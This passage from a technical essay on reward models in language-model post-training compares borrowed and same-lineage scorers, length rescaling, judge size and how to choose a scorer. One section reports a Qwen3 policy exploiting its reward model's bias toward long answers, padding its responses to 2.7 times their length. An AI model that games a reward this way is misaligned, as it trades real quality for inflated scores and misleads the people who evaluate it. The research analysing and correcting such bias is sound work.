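Here $\ell$ is the response's length, $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length, and $\alpha$ was 0.00133 in the chat experiments. AlpacaEval corrects for length in the results below, while Arena-Hard does not.

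| Policy | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average tokens on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO with length rescaling | 85.9 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with length rescaling | 92.8 | 55.8 | 765 |

With plain GRPO, the smaller policy's answers became 2.7 times as long, and its AlpacaEval score fell by 6 points even as its Arena-Hard score rose by 19. With length rescaling, the AlpacaEval score rose instead. The Llama-based reward model evidently contained useful information about Qwen's responses, but the policy could also exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers.

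Doubling a response's length from the average lowers its reward by only about 0.13%. This small penalty probably works because the sigmoid flattens at high scores. Near the reference, one more point of raw score adds about 0.23 to the reward, far more than the penalty takes away. Seven points above the reference, another point adds only 0.0006, so padding an answer to gain that point no longer raises its reward.

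Scorers built from a policy's own checkpoint can also be biased towards length, as the SaluteDevices experiment with its own model showed, so the bias may have nothing to do with borrowing.

A developer who can't change a borrowed scorer can still use it only on prompts where its scores are reliable. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses a different version of the same public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with a linear length penalty. On prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The researchers also rejected prompts that involved complex instructions or agent tasks, because the reward model couldn't reliably determine whether a response met all the constraints. They instead trained the released model on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF.

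### The comparison that is missing

| Policy | Scorer's starting model | Comparisons used to train the scorer | Use of the reward | Reported comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu's preference data | Scorer's weights initialised PPO's value model | Program checks with and without the scores |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 SFT | DeepSeek's preference data | GRPO | No rival scorer |
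| Qwen2.5-Math | Its own SFT model | Solutions by Qwen's mathematics models | GRPO, combined with answer checks | No rival scorer |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | The same distilled model | 164,000 pairs, including HelpSteer3 | Tournament results as scores for GRPO | Two judges with different training rewards |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-235B Thinking | HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena, synthetic safety data | Ring of comparisons, then GRPO | No rival scorer |
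| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | The same sources | All pairs, then GRPO | Policy before and after RLHF |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3-235B Thinking | HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena, newer human comparisons | GRPO in two stages | No rival scorer |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B, in Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork data, curated by people and AI | Sigmoid of the score gap, then GRPO | With and without length rescaling |
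| Rufus-Air | Qwen3-8B | Skywork data, curated by people and AI | Score with a linear length penalty | Different sets of prompts |

None of these projects trained the same policy with both a borrowed scorer and a comparable scorer from the policy's own lineage. Their successes with borrowed scorers therefore don't show whether a same-lineage scorer would have done better. The Qwen-based judge raised Nemotron-Cascade 2's creative writing score by about 30 points, but a judge built from a Nemotron model might have raised it by 20 or by 40.

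NVIDIA may have had no better option. It released Nemotron 3 Nano before the larger models in the series, and a judge built from Nano would have had about a seventh as many parameters as the Qwen judge.

Li and colleagues could easily extend their experiment by training Qwen3-8B again with the reward model that the Rufus-Air project used, which comes from the same Skywork series but is based on Qwen3-8B. If the two reward models had the same training data, the main difference between the runs would be the model each reward model was based on.

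### Why borrowing may work in these recipes

Judge size is the best-tested explanation. Raychev and colleagues kept the policy at 4 billion parameters and varied the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion. Larger judges generally trained better policies, and the gains continued beyond the policy's own size. Across their 16 runs, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for judges that gave only a verdict and 116 for judges that reasoned first. However, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

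All of those models belonged to the Qwen3 family, but they may differ in ways other than size, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate its effect. Whether a larger scorer can make up for coming from a different family than the model it scores is conjecture. The Nemotron recipes don't settle the question either, although NVIDIA's judge had seven times as many parameters as Nemotron 3 Nano and only twice as many as Nemotron 3 Super.

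Comparing two responses may also help. NVIDIA chose a generative judge partly because earlier studies had found that such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and are harder to exploit. But the advantage seems to depend on size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the best ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7% across seven benchmarks, ahead of the paper's 7-billion-parameter judge at 64.8%. The paper's 32-billion-parameter judge reached 73.0%, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter ordinary model at 71.8%. These models had different training data, and the figures measure accuracy, which is an unreliable guide to how well a judge trains a policy. To isolate the effect of comparing responses, someone would have to train a policy twice with the same large model as judge, once scoring responses singly and once in pairs.

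GRPO has no value model, which removes one possible cause of the PPO failures. This is consistent with the results of Razin and colleagues, whose borrowed reward models improved all six policies with RLOO, which also has no value model. It is still conjecture that removing the value model made the difference.

The evidence partly supports the idea that the spread of the rewards matters. Razin and colleagues isolated its effect by reducing the spread of a perfectly accurate scorer's rewards, which slowed training. NVIDIA's tie-breaker gives tied responses different scores, and GRPO rescales the gaps that remain. Both should help when a judge rates most of the policy's responses about equally, but NVIDIA's description of the method doesn't include a run without the tie-breaker.

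Nemotron 3 Nano had also learned partly from text written by Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, the judge's starting model. NVIDIA used that model to write 4.3 million scientific questions and answers for Nemotron's pretraining, and some of the chat responses in its fine-tuning data came from the same model. This may have reduced both the distribution shift and any mismatch in style, though nobody has tested it. A policy that had never learned from Qwen's text would be a harder case.

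### Choosing whether to borrow, retrain or rebuild

Before choosing a reward model, a developer should set aside the prompts whose answers a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that used no reward model because a program could check every answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a move in the same direction, attributing essentially all of the model's post-training gains to larger, more varied and more easily verified tasks rather than to a new training algorithm.

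For the remaining prompts, the developer can borrow, retrain, or rebuild a scorer. Borrowing means using an existing scorer unchanged. Retraining means training again from that scorer's starting model, with comparisons of the new policy's responses added to the data. Rebuilding means training a new scorer from a checkpoint in the new policy's lineage, which requires no new labels if the old comparisons are available. The choice depends mainly on how much the policy has changed, how many new labels the developer can afford, and how training will use the reward.

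| Change of policy | Best-of-N, or choosing pairs for DPO | Policy-gradient training with a few hundred new labels | Policy-gradient training with thousands of new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later checkpoint on the same branch | Keep the old scorer | Keep it if it passes the tests and a pilot run | Retrain on old and new comparisons |
| Same pretrained model, different post-training | Borrow the scorer that best ranks the new policy's responses | Rebuild on existing comparisons | Rebuild on old and new comparisons |
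| A different model family | Borrow the scorer that best ranks the new policy's responses | Rebuild on existing comparisons, and pilot the result against a large borrowed judge | Rebuild on old and new comparisons, or retrain the large judge, and pilot both |

The middle row is based on the controlled experiment with Tulu and Llama. The bottom row is less certain because the successful recipes and the failed PPO runs support different choices, so its advice is to try both.

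A few hundred labels are more useful for testing a reward model than for training it. They can show that it ranks the new policy's responses badly, but they are too few to adapt it much to that policy.

Detailed annotations can be an exception. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) deals with AI agents that must not reveal private information. Language models that hadn't been trained to judge agreed with people on only 43% to 52% of comparisons, and using one directly as the reward made the policy worse than before training. Training the models to judge raised their accuracy by 29 to 34 points. But the best reward came from a model without this training that read people's annotations for each prompt as part of its input. This method works only on prompts that people have annotated.

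The compute needed to run the scorer also matters. With Nemotron 3 Nano's settings of 128 prompts and 16 responses to each, the ring needs a model seven times the policy's size to write 2,048 judgements at every training step. An ordinary reward model would score the same responses without writing anything. If a rebuilt reward model matches the large judge in a pilot, the rebuilt one is the better choice for a long run.
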